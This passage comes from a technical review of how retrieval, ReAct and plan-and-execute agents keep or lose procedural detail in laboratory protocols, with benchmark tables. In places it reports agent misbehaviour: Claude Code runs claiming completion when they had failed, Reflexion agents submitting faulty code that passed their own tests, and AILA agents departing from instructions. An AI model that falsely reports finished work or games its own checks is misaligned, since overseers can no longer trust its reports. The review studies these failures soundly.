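This rule matters because a methods paragraph often describes several set-ups. If one group of cells grew at 37 °C in DMEM and another grew at 33 °C in a different medium, the paragraph contains both the right temperature and an acceptable medium, but neither group meets the request. A model could easily combine that temperature with that medium and produce conditions that nobody used.

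The researchers tested how well 19 search methods placed relevant paragraphs near the top of the first ten results. On a scale from 0 to 1, BM25 averaged 0.145 and the best vector search 0.290. The best method reached 0.386 on cell culture but only 0.092 on tests for particular proteins, where the paragraphs often lacked the requested quantities or described a different assay.

Liang and colleagues examined 300 highly ranked but irrelevant results by hand and found that 90% failed at least one of the conditions in the query. Most were close matches with a wrong number, material or exclusion, which are harder for a reader to notice than documents on another subject.

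The best method of rewriting the query raised the score only from 0.290 to 0.317. Splitting the query into separate parts lowered the score to 0.232, because each part could match a different set-up. Having a model write an imaginary answer and then searching for similar text lowered it to 0.272, and the researchers attribute this to details the model invented.

Reranking the top 100 paragraphs worked better, raising the average score to 0.474. A reranker is a model that reads the query and each candidate passage together, instead of comparing vectors made separately for the two.

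The team also had GPT-5.2 extract a separate record for every set-up and ranked paragraphs by how many conditions a single record met. This scored 0.774, which probably overstates the benefit. The team had used the same records to choose which paragraphs to consider as possible correct answers, so every correct answer already matched a record on all or nearly all of the conditions. Keeping each set-up separate would probably still prevent some mixing.

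### One search or several

A basic RAG system searches only once, so if that search misses the oxygen level, the model can't search for it again. An agent can read the first results, identify what is missing and search again. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes such agents as an extension of RAG to several steps.

Liang and colleagues compared a single search with an agent that could reword the query and search repeatedly, using 30 of their queries on the open web. The single search found at least one relevant passage in its top ten for 30% of the queries, and the agent did so for 80%. Only about 35% of the agent's top ten passages were relevant, though, so the model still had to filter out most of them.

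SearchR1-32B, the agent in the *SAGE* test, can search repeatedly but made only 1.1 to 1.2 searches per question, so it worked almost like basic RAG. EMBL AI Librarian sends up to seven different queries at once but does not search again after reading the results. This lets it cover several synonyms for a reagent, but if a paper says "we passaged cells as previously described", it cannot go on to look for the earlier paper.

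Repeated search may also reduce the disadvantage of keyword search, since an agent can try other words when the first ones fail. According to *EMBL AI LIBRARIAN*, Pi-Serini used BM25 keyword search with tools for browsing and reading documents, and it matched leading research agents.

### Details the model leaves out

A model can also omit details that the search did find. More passages make an answer easier to support, but do not ensure it is complete. In the SpectraQuery tests, GPT-5 judged whether retrieved evidence supported every claim in the answers to 30 questions. The share of fully supported answers rose from 83.3% with five passages to 93.3% with ten and 96.7% with fifteen.

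An answer that leaves out every temperature in a protocol can still get full marks on this measure, because it makes no unsupported claim about temperature. The search was also less complete than the high scores might suggest. Vangara and colleagues had experts choose the five most relevant papers for each question, and the top five results recovered 60% of them on average. Those five passages came from an average of only 2.3 different papers.

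A model can still produce a poor plan when it has the right document. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, nine models with internet access received a published protocol and had to answer questions based on changes that scientists had made to it. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The tasks are deliberately difficult and depend on judgment about later steps, so these scores do not measure how accurately models copy a protocol.

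### BioMARS 2.0 compared with FlashRAG

In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues tested how much detail different retrieval systems keep. They compared BioMARS 2.0 with FlashRAG, a toolkit for building RAG systems. Both produced protocols for 47 tasks with each of four backbone models, 376 in all.

BioMARS 2.0 adds several safeguards to basic RAG. It reduces the risk of mixing protocols by choosing one main article, checking that the starting material, operation and intended product fit the request. It keeps the full text, divides it at the article's own headings, and collects evidence on operations, materials, recipes, timing and troubleshooting. For operations and timing, it extracts supporting quotations, and a program checks that they occur in the source. The system then plans the protocol, writes it and checks the result against fixed rules.

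The scores are out of 100 on the BioMARS 2.0 rubric:

| Backbone model | FlashRAG | BioMARS 2.0 | Gain in points | Relative gain | Tasks better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.80 | 86.71 | 12.91 | 17.5% | 40 / 1 / 6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 78.35 | 94.69 | 16.34 | 20.9% | 44 / 0 / 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.98 | 93.89 | 11.92 | 14.5% | 40 / 1 / 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 76.51 | 90.11 | 13.60 | 17.8% | 42 / 1 / 4 |

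The gains were consistent across models. With BioMARS 2.0, even GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, scored higher than any of the four models did with FlashRAG. For these tasks, the software around the model affected scores more than the choice of model did.

Accuracy improved by 6.74 to 11.32 points out of 30, and procedural detail by 2.87 to 4.21 points out of 10. Together, these gains made up more than half of the total gain for every model. The gain in detail is especially large for a 10-point scale, since a 4-point gain means the average share of source parameters in the protocol rose by 40 percentage points.

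One of the tasks was to grow retinal tissue from mouse stem cells. With Qwen 3.6 Flash as the backbone, BioMARS 2.0 specified 5% oxygen for days 0 to 10 and 20% after that, as well as a complete change of medium on day 26, followed by half-changes every two days. The FlashRAG protocol left out the oxygen levels and this schedule, so a reader following it would not know how to set the incubator or when to feed the cells.

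The example does not show where FlashRAG lost the information. The search may have missed the article, the retrieved chunk may have lacked the schedule, or the model may have read the schedule and left it out. Qiu and colleagues do not report FlashRAG's settings, such as its chunk size or the number of passages it passed to the model, so it is unclear how strong a baseline it was.

BioMARS 2.0 and this version of FlashRAG differed in their choice of source, their planning and their checks. The comparison therefore supports using the complete BioMARS 2.0 system over this version of FlashRAG, but it cannot show how much of the gain came from planning. A test of planning alone would give both systems the same article and the same final checks.

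The rubric gives higher scores for agreement with one source article, so it may also have favoured BioMARS 2.0, which selects one main source and follows it closely.

### From the protocol to instrument calls

BioMARS 2.0 can lose further detail when it turns a finished protocol into calls to laboratory functions. Qiu and colleagues scored this stage on 119 steps, using two of the models. Scores are out of 100:

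| What the score covers | Qwen 3.6 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right operations | 94.29 | 93.20 |
| Filling in known values | 83.33 | 71.64 |
| Using the right objects and handling | 76.58 | 80.36 |
| Keeping the required order | 96.67 | 93.75 |
| Dealing with unknown information | 97.87 | 95.74 |
| Overall | 85.56 | 83.68 |

Both models chose and ordered operations well but had more trouble with the values in each call and with tracking samples and containers. On known values, DeepSeek was almost 12 points behind the other model, a difference that isn't visible in the overall scores.

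These results probably describe favourable conditions. The team chose the 119 steps from a set of 206, partly according to whether the robotic platform could carry them out. The instrument calls were also scored against the generated protocol, not the original article, so if the system had dropped an oxygen level while writing the protocol, the omission would not have lowered the score.

### ProAgent and the value of a protocol collection

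Research articles are a difficult source because their methods sections are often compressed. Liu and colleagues built a RAG agent for BioProBench, called ProAgent, that instead searches the benchmark's collection of full protocols.

ProAgent first identifies the type of task. It searches short chunks for factual questions and error correction, and longer ones for ordering steps or writing a protocol. It combines keyword and vector search, then passes the results to the model that performed best on that type of task when tested without retrieval.

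Retrieval produced large gains on BioProBench's own tests:

| Test | Without retrieval | ProAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about amounts, parameters and operations, accuracy | 70.27% | 85.08% |
| Finding errors in steps, F1 score | 59.27% | 81.9% |
| Writing protocols, step recall | 42.8% | 62.24% |
| 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, accuracy | 60% | 64% |

The F1 score combines the share of errors that the system found with the share of its error reports that were correct. The table's comparison uses the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 reached 64.03% without retrieval, so the gain over the strongest model was closer to 18 points than 23.

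Step recall rose by 19 points, but ProAgent still missed nearly 38% of the steps in the reference protocols. Step recall is a poor test of amounts, so accuracy on factual questions is better evidence that retrieval helped with procedural detail.

A more serious doubt arises because the team made the BioProBench tests from the same collection that ProAgent searches. It is unclear from the main account of the agent whether the test protocols were still in that collection. If they were, ProAgent could sometimes look up the protocol a question was based on. The tests would then fairly measure how well it finds a known document, but give little evidence of how well it plans an experiment that the collection does not cover.

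The LAB-Bench questions came from elsewhere, so the result on them is more informative about new tasks. The gain there was only 4 percentage points, or about four questions. It could also be smaller because LAB-Bench questions already provide the text of the protocol.

### EMBL AI Librarian and protocol troubleshooting

EMBL AI Librarian, published in July 2026, gave similarly modest results on ProtocolQA, the protocol test within LAB-Bench. Its developers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with and without evidence from the service. Models could decline to answer by choosing "insufficient information". Coverage is the share of questions that a model answered, and precision is the share of those answers that were correct:

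| Model | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 55.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o with Librarian | 88.0% | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.5% | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with Librarian | 99.1% | 73.8% | 73.1% |

With retrieval, GPT-5.4 declined fewer questions and was right about as often when it did answer, so its overall accuracy rose. GPT-4o declined more questions, and although a larger share of its answers were right, its overall accuracy fell slightly because it answered fewer questions. For a laboratory, the change in GPT-4o could still be an improvement if a wrong correction would waste more time than no answer.

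The paper is inconsistent about which questions were used. It states that the results without Librarian come from the full LAB-Bench and those with Librarian from a public subset of about 80%. Yet all the GPT scores fit a total of 108 questions, the size of the public ProtocolQA set. Assuming that total, GPT-5.4 answered 75 questions correctly without Librarian and 79 with it, while GPT-4o answered 57 and 56. Each model was therefore probably tested on the same questions with and without Librarian, but the human score of 79% may come from a different set.

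Either way, the changes are too small to show whether retrieval helps. Even if Librarian had corrected four of GPT-5.4's wrong answers without spoiling any right ones, a change at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight (sign test, p = 0.125).

The test also limited retrieval to one search and at most 1,500 characters of evidence, roughly 250 words. A passage of that length might contain one useful incubation time, but it could not hold a long procedure with its exceptions and troubleshooting notes. When the search found nothing, the model answered from the original question alone.

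Retrieval helped far more with questions about facts in particular papers. On the 91 questions whose source paper the team could fetch, GPT-5.4 answered 17.6% correctly from memory, 70.3% with ordinary web search and 78.9% with Librarian. Those questions required a fact the model was unlikely to have memorised. On ProtocolQA, a good answer may depend more on reasoning about the procedure than on finding another document.

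Newer models have also improved on ProtocolQA without this kind of help. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported 83% accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 108 public questions. The two studies may have used different prompts, but the improvement over GPT-5.4 is several times the gain from Librarian.

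## How ReAct works and which details it loses

Retrieval can give a model information from a manual, but it can't show which pipette is attached to the robot today or whether the last command worked. ReAct lets the model find out such things as it works. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined two earlier ways of using language models, one in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering and another in which it chose actions, such as searches or moves in a game.

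### The loop

At step t, the model works from a context made up of everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each a is an action, and each o is an observation, which is whatever came back from outside the model. The context also holds the request, some instructions and usually a few worked examples. The model chooses its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the whole context, written π(aₜ | cₜ).

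Yao and colleagues' change was to enlarge the set of possible actions:

Â = A ∪ L

A is the set of actions the software can carry out, and L is the set of all possible text. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it stays in the context and can influence later choices.

In its simplest form, the loop looks like this:

```
context = instructions + examples + request
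repeat up to the step limit:
    thought = model(context)
    add thought to context
    action = model(context)
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = run(action)
    add action and observation to context
return no answer
```

In the question-answering tests, ReAct placed a thought before every action. For longer tasks, it left the timing of thoughts to the model.

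A run ends when the model chooses the finish action or reaches the step limit. In the original tests, the limit was seven steps for one set of questions and five for the other, because more steps did not improve the results. The loop does not check the answer, so a model can finish with a protocol that has no incubation time.

### Looking up a volume limit

Suppose an agent has to write the robot step that adds 2 microlitres of template DNA to a PCR tube. The robot carries two pipettes, and the agent can query its current set-up. An invented run might go like this:

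| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The volume is small, so the pipette's minimum matters | Look up the left pipette | Range of 20 to 300 microlitres |
| 2 | The left pipette cannot measure 2 microlitres | Look up the right pipette | Range of 1 to 20 microlitres |
| 3 | The right pipette can, but it needs tips that fit | Look up the tip racks | Suitable tips in slot 4 |
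| 4 | The step now has a volume, a pipette and tips | Finish with the transfer step | None |

A single search of the manufacturer's manual could return the range of every pipette the company sells, but not which two are on this robot or where the tips are. The result of the model's first look-up was also the only reason for the second.

The weakness is that nothing required the model to do the first look-up. It could have skipped to the last turn and assigned the transfer to the left pipette, and the loop would have accepted that answer too.

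### The original comparison with reasoning alone

Yao and colleagues ran most of their tests on PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia pages, and FEVER questions ask whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The ReAct agent could open a page, find a word on it or finish. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
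|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Reasoning only, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, then the most common answer if ReAct did not finish | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Most common answer, then ReAct if there was no majority | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat a single round of reasoning on FEVER but not on HotpotQA. Combinations of ReAct and reasoning alone did best, probably because some questions needed a search and the model could answer others from memory. The search tool was deliberately weak and returned only the first five sentences of a page, so these scores are limited evidence of how ReAct would perform with a good search engine.

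The team then read 200 runs, half from each method and half with wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures for reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. These errors included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

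Having fewer invented details but more stalled runs could be a good exchange for a laboratory, since a person is more likely to notice a stalled run than an invented volume. But even among ReAct's correct answers, 6% rested on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for reasoning alone.

Thoughts helped more in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With its best prompt, ReAct completed 71% of 134 tasks, compared with 45% for the best version that acted without thoughts. ReAct averaged 57% over six prompts, so the choice of worked examples mattered a good deal.

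*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's ALFWorld results to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, not to the mixing of thoughts and actions. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. If this explanation is right, a worked example for one pipetting robot might not help much with another. Developers now train models to use tools, so current agents depend less on such examples, and neither ReAct's 2022 scores nor the 2024 criticism is a good guide to how often these agents succeed.

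### Reflexion and AutoGPT

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets agents learn from a failed attempt without retraining the model. An actor, which can be a ReAct agent, tries the task and an evaluator judges the result. If the attempt failed, a language model writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do differently. The actor then starts again with the note in its context. The software keeps at most three notes.

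In ALFWorld, the agent wrote a note whenever it got the same response to the same action more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. Over repeated attempts, it completed 130 of 134 tasks, while ReAct without notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the notes did not help, and the team ended the test after four attempts.

Reflexion depends heavily on the quality of its evaluator. In programming tasks, GPT-4 judged its code using tests it had written itself. On one benchmark, only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On another, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77% because the agent submitted faulty programs that had passed its own tests.

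GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own programs without testing them than when it didn't criticise them at all. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, it solved 60% at the first attempt, 68% with tests and self-critical notes, and 52% with notes alone. Shinn and colleagues suggest that, without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already right and went on to make harmful edits. An agent that criticises its own protocol might similarly replace an unusual but accurate incubation time with a wrong one, unless it can compare the time with a source.

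Reflexion also relies on being able to start again. That is easy with a draft protocol, but a dish of cells that has received the wrong medium cannot go back to its earlier state.

AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, applies a similar loop to broader goals. The user states a goal, and the model sets its own tasks, runs a command, reads the result and revises its next step. Its prompt includes instructions to write a plan and some self-criticism at each turn, so the model criticizes its work during the attempt and not just after a failure.

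In ReAct, the model generates its own tasks, which saves the user from listing them all but leaves the scope of the work up to the model. If the tasks include finding a PCR protocol and adapting it to 24 samples, but not checking the pipettes, the model can complete them all and still produce a transfer that the robot cannot make.

### What Coscientist and ChemCrow got from their tools

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, describe Coscientist and suggest ReAct as a possible improvement to it. Coscientist already worked much like ReAct, because its GPT-4 planner received the output of each command before choosing the next.

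In one test, Coscientist had to use a heater-shaker, a robot module released after GPT-4's training data ended. Its first program had the wrong name for one of the module's functions. Coscientist then searched the robot's documentation, which the software had indexed for vector search, corrected the name and ran the program successfully. Retrieval supplied the right name, and the loop let the planner look it up after the first program failed.

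Coscientist also relied a good deal on people and other software. Researchers moved the plates by hand and provided the stock solutions. In a test where it had to identify coloured liquids from light measurements, they gave it a hint to think about how colours absorb light.

Coscientist wrote working code to analyse a caffeine sample in a remote laboratory by liquid chromatography, which separates the components of a mixture. The laboratory's own software chose the column, the solvents and how the solvent mixture changed during the run. The instrument also injected an air bubble with the sample, and the code could not have revealed this.

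Coscientist's best-known scores are weak evidence about procedural detail. Boiko and colleagues rated written procedures for making seven compounds from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass. A procedure could score 3 without listing the steps, and 4 if it was detailed and accurate but left out reagent quantities. However, GPT-4 with web search earned a 5 in every trial for four of the compounds, so it could often find the amounts when they were easy to look up.

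ChemCrow, which also appeared in 2023, explicitly uses the ReAct format. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, gave GPT-4 a set of 18 tools for tasks such as searching the literature, finding prices and planning reactions.

Some information appears only after an agent acts, as when ChemCrow submits procedures to a robotic platform at IBM. The platform checks each procedure and often rejects it with a message such as "not enough solvent". ChemCrow revises the procedure in response and resubmits it until the platform accepts it. A literature search could not have supplied these messages, because they concern one procedure on one machine.

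As with the centrifuge speed that BioProAgent lowered, a value the machine accepts may still be wrong for the experiment. Adding solvent also dilutes the mixture. The platform did produce the expected compounds in the four cases the team ran.

Most of the procedural detail came from the tools. An IBM program turned each planned reaction into steps with conditions, and ChemCrow asked the user for permission before starting the robot. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that someone could probably get the same result by using the same tools one at a time. ChemCrow therefore shows that a loop can connect specialised programs and respond to their errors, but not that ReAct makes a model better at working out quantities itself.

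Four chemists compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools on 14 tasks. They generally preferred ChemCrow, especially on harder tasks, but GPT-4 did better on a few well-known compounds that it could describe from memory. An LLM judge favoured GPT-4, whose answers were more fluent and looked more complete. This is another reason not to rely on an LLM judge to find missing or incorrect details.

Dependence on tools causes practical problems. A 2026 review, *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, describes ChemCrow as complicated to install, with a fragile chain of software and unreliable tool calls in complex cases. If a tool fails without returning a clear error, the model may have no sign that anything needs correcting.

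### Where the loop loses details

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call the ReAct loop "easy to draw and hard to validate". The model has to choose a sensible next step, fill in the tool call correctly, notice when a result is incomplete, remember what matters and stop for the right reason. A mistake at any of these points can drop a detail from the protocol.

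**Earlier values.** The context grows with every turn, and the model can overlook something it has already read. In one of Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent found both on the same desk and picked up the mug. It then went to another desk to look for a lamp, wrongly concluded that one was there and tried twice to switch it on. A laboratory agent could read that a buffer is a tenfold concentrate and, many turns later, calculate volumes as if it were ready to use.

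A larger context window lets the model take in more text, but the old value may still be among dozens of other numbers, including some that a later step has replaced. If the history becomes too long, the software has to cut or summarise it, and a summary might record that the agent prepared the buffer but omit its concentration. None of the ReAct tests described here measured how often this happens in protocols.

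In a plain ReAct loop, a check happens only if the model initiates it. Zhu and Cai discuss AILA, a group of agents that operate atomic-force microscopes, which map surfaces with a very fine probe. The agents' subject knowledge did not reliably lead to competent laboratory work, and they sometimes departed from their instructions, a behavior the AILA researchers call "sleepwalking". Software can make some checks compulsory. ChemCrow, for example, runs certain safety checks whenever a user asks for a synthesis, whether or not the model initiates them. A similar rule could check that every volume is within the pipette's range.

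If a ReAct agent repeats a liquid transfer, it doubles the volume in the tube, whereas repeating a web search only wastes time. This could happen if the robot delivers the liquid but its confirmation fails to arrive, so the transfer appears to have failed and the agent tries again. A step limit would not prevent this, since one repetition is enough. The agent needs a record of what the robot has actually done, or a way to measure the tube's contents.

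**Early stopping.** The model decides when to finish, so it can leave out details by stopping too soon. For example, it may stop once it has listed all the reagents for a PCR protocol, before working out the cycling times. Reflexion's programming results show that having the model write its own tests does not necessarily solve this, because the tests can have the same gaps as the answer.

ReAct can lose consistency across a whole procedure because it chooses one action at a time, while many quantities depend on later steps. For example, an agent might write instructions for a PCR reagent mix for 24 samples, then add two controls several turns later. The mix now has to cover 26 reactions, but the loop has no step that revises the earlier amount. The model can write a plan as one of its thoughts, as Yao and colleagues' agents often did, but nothing in the loop makes later steps agree with that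 plan.

### ReAct and plain prompting on research plans

In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) compared ReAct with plain prompting for writing research plans. They took ideas from 200 papers at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and asked models to plan each study. The plain prompt was a one-line instruction and the section titles. The ReAct agent could also run up to five literature searches and read summaries, but not the full text, of up to five papers.

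An LLM judge answered yes-or-no questions about whether each plan covered the important elements of the original study. The scores are percentages of yes answers, with plain prompting first and ReAct second:

| Section of the plan | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 40.7 → 50.6 | 58.5 → 62.3 | 60.9 → 61.4 |
| Key literature | 22.4 → 35.6 | 38.1 → 44.5 | 47.7 → 48.1 |
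| Methods | 34.2 → 44.9 | 65.9 → 67.3 | 70.9 → 68.4 |
| Experimental design | 28.9 → 40.5 | 51.6 → 55.2 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Resources and ethics | 48.7 → 65.6 | 69.5 → 76.4 | 73.8 → 75.9 |
| Average | 34.9 → 47.4 | 56.7 → 61.1 | 62.0 → 61.9 |

Huang and colleagues' results for ReAct are more mixed than their conclusion that it does not surpass simpler methods. ReAct helped GPT-4.1 in every section and GPT-5-mini to a lesser extent. GPT-5 gained nothing overall and did slightly worse with it on methods and experimental design, the two sections closest to a procedure.

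Some of the gains may have come from fuller instructions. With detailed instructions and an example plan, but no tools, GPT-4.1's average rose to 40.8, still well below its ReAct score of 47.4. GPT-5 scored 63.2 with the same prompt, better than with ReAct.

Poor search results are part of the explanation. In one case, GPT-5 recalled an important 2015 paper without tools. As a ReAct agent, it searched for the paper by title and author, but the search engine returned only papers from 2016 onwards. The excerpt of its final plan cites other work. Even when the team supplied up to three carefully chosen papers, GPT-5's average score rose by only 0.2 points, and its literature score fell by 3.9.

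The questions also concern broad choices, such as whether a plan includes a suitable comparison, so they would probably not reveal a missing temperature or volume. Idea2Plan suggests that searching helps most for models with less prior knowledge, but it does not test whether ReAct preserves the details of a laboratory protocol.

### High scores and unfinished work

*FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tested agents on scientific work at a computer. These agents, which include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, run code, read the results and decide what to do next, so they face many of the same problems as a ReAct agent. But *FrontierChallenge* does not compare them with a different design, and neither it nor Idea2Plan involves bench work.

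In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells growing into a gap. A scientist has already grown the cells, taken the images and outlined each gap. The agent must measure the gaps, compare two groups and deliver a script, tables, plots and a report. Another task uses a photograph of a finished chemical test plate.

The team ran 12 models on 97 tasks. Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100, but the share of tasks that met every requirement ranged from 3.1% to 20.6%. The best two combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex and Grok 4.6 with Claude Code, each completed 20 tasks. The difference between average scores and pass rates varied by field:

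| Field | Tasks | Highest average score | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

Small error rates add up quickly when every setting in a protocol has to be right. If a protocol has 20 settings and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Its average score across the settings would still be about 95%.

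A failed task may still be useful, because one missing file or inadequate figure is enough to fail it. GPT-5.6 Sol judged some of the requirements, including in its own work, and the team ran each combination only once. The exact ranking is therefore less informative than the large gap between partial and complete work, which appeared for every model.

The models averaged between 2.2 million and 13.7 million input tokens per task, mostly because the software resends the history at each step. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 98.8% of the input was text cached from earlier calls. An agent can therefore receive the right value many times and still leave it out of the final files.

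At least one tool error occurred in 94.2% of the successful Claude Code runs and 80.7% of the failed ones, so tool errors were not a sign of failure. Agents often recovered from an error message, as Coscientist did with the heater-shaker, but a missing item in the final files may produce no message.

The agents' own reports were a poor guide to whether they had finished. Of 849 failed Claude Code runs, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message worded as if the task were complete, as did 90.1% of the successful runs. About 14.5% of the runs that ended this way had passed, compared with 12.5% of all Claude Code runs, so a claim of completion was weak evidence of success.

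## How plan-and-execute works and which details it loses

A ReAct agent that adds two controls late in a PCR set-up may not recalculate the reagent mix it sized for 24 samples. A plan-and-execute agent is more likely to get this right because it puts the controls and the mix in one plan before any step runs. But some numbers in a protocol depend on results, so they aren't available when the planner writes the plan.

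### The planner, the plan and the executor

The executor may carry out a step by calling a tool, writing instrument code or giving instructions to a person. With an optional replanner, which changes the remaining steps when a result makes them unsuitable, the design looks like this:

```
plan = planner(request, documents)
results = empty list
while plan has steps left:
    step = take the next step from plan
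    result = executor(step, results)
    add result to results
    if replanning is on and result calls for it:
        plan = replanner(request, plan, results)
return results
```

Without the last two lines of the loop, the plan stays fixed. The executor can be a ReAct agent that takes several actions to finish one step, so the two designs are often combined.

A plan can be a numbered list in prose, but some laboratory software stores it as a series of records. *BioAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that learns laboratory skills, represents a protocol P as:

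Q(P) = (q₁, …, qₙ), where qᵢ = (oᵢ, bᵢ, gᵢ)

Each requirement q consists of an operation o, the objects and parameters b, and the outcome g that the operation must produce. A requirement also has preconditions and constraints on samples, containers, liquids and timing. A task succeeds only if every mandatory outcome occurs in the right order and the constraints hold throughout.

In this form, the middle step of the BioMARS 2.0 medium change might look like this:

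| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Operation | Transfer liquid |
| Objects | From bottle R8 to dish R23 |
| Parameters | Medium: LIF + 2i; volume: not given |
| Precondition | The old medium is no longer in R23 |
| Required outcome | R23 contains fresh medium |

A program can list every empty field in such records. In BioAgent, a language model fills in the records from its own knowledge, and people then confirm the records' meaning and order. They could tell a guessed volume from a copied one only if the record listed the source of each value.

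Software can also reject a plan that breaks set rules. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins without living cells, and a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo carried them out. A validation program checked that each design was fully specified and that the laboratory could run it. For the first round, GPT-5 had no example reactions or earlier results, so it chose the reagent amounts entirely from its training, and the program could not check whether those amounts were good.

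### Plan-and-Solve and ReWOO

Planning before solving began as a change to the prompt. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked a model to devise a plan for a problem and then carry it out, instead of just asking it to think step by step. They wanted to stop models from skipping steps in arithmetic problems. A longer version of the prompt also told the model to pick out the relevant quantities and calculate intermediate results.

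On 100 school mathematics problems, the longer prompt reduced the share of answers with a missing step from 12% to 7%, but the share that misunderstood the problem stayed at 27%. The same probably applies to laboratory plans. Listing the steps helps prevent omissions, but a model that has misread the aim could still write a complete plan for the wrong experiment.

Plan-and-Solve used no tools. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), short for "reasoning without observation", applied the same plan-first approach to agents that use them. A planner writes all the tool calls at the start, other components run them, and a final model writes the answer from the plan and the results. Since the planner writes the plan before any results exist, it gives each future result a label and uses that label in later steps.

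The pipette example from the ReAct section could become this plan:

```
E1 = look up the range of the left pipette
E2 = look up the range of the right pipette
E3 = choose a pipette for 2 microlitres, given E1 and E2
E4 = find tips that fit the pipette in E3
```

The labels let the planner leave the choice of pipette open instead of guessing. Unlike the ReAct version, this plan has to include requests for both ranges from the start. It also has no step for when neither pipette can measure 2 microlitres.

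ReWOO's main selling point was cost. It used about a fifth as many tokens as ReAct on HotpotQA, with slightly better accuracy. The saving comes from not resending the history. If the starting context has C tokens and each of n steps adds s tokens, a simple ReAct loop reads this many in total:

nC + s × n(n − 1)/2

A system that calls one planner and one final model processes about 2C + ns input tokens, where C is the number of context tokens, n the number of steps and s the number of tokens per step. This excludes any models used as tools. With 1,000 tokens of context and ten steps of 300 tokens each, the total is 5,000, compared with 23,500 for a ReAct agent that rereads the context and all earlier steps at each call. The difference matters less now that software can cache repeated text and process it with less computation.

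### Fixed, revised and gradually refined plans

A person can review all of a fixed plan before any of it is carried out. A fixed plan also helps researchers test execution separately from planning. *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which each task has one frozen plan, given to agents in three forms, including an SOP in ordinary language. Differences in results between the forms therefore can't be due to the quality of the original plan. Comparisons of laboratory agents rarely have this control.

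If the plan can change, someone or something has to decide when a result calls for a change and what to change. In September 2026, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon tested a related decision in *LabBench*, which is not the LAB-Bench that includes ProtocolQA. They took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics experiments, gave agents everything the laboratory had at that point, and asked for the next step. Each task had 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

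GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18.4% and 29.6%. The agents generally interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. They did much better with a one-sentence hint, which suggests they had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it.

Choosing a new experiment is harder than correcting a volume, and another laboratory might have made a different but sensible decision. Still, the result is a reason for caution about replanning, because a replanner lets an agent respond to a surprising result, and the agent may respond badly.

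The third approach is to make a coarse plan and fill in the details one module at a time. ProtoPilot does this, and BioMARS 2.0 similarly makes a structured plan before it writes out the steps. Such a system can take the details of earlier modules into account when it writes later ones, but not necessarily experimental results, because it may finish writing every module before the laboratory work starts.

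| Type of plan | When the system sets the quantities | What an experimental result can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Before the first step, except for labelled blanks | The contents of the blanks |
| Revised after results | Before the first step, and again at each revision | Any step that has not yet run |
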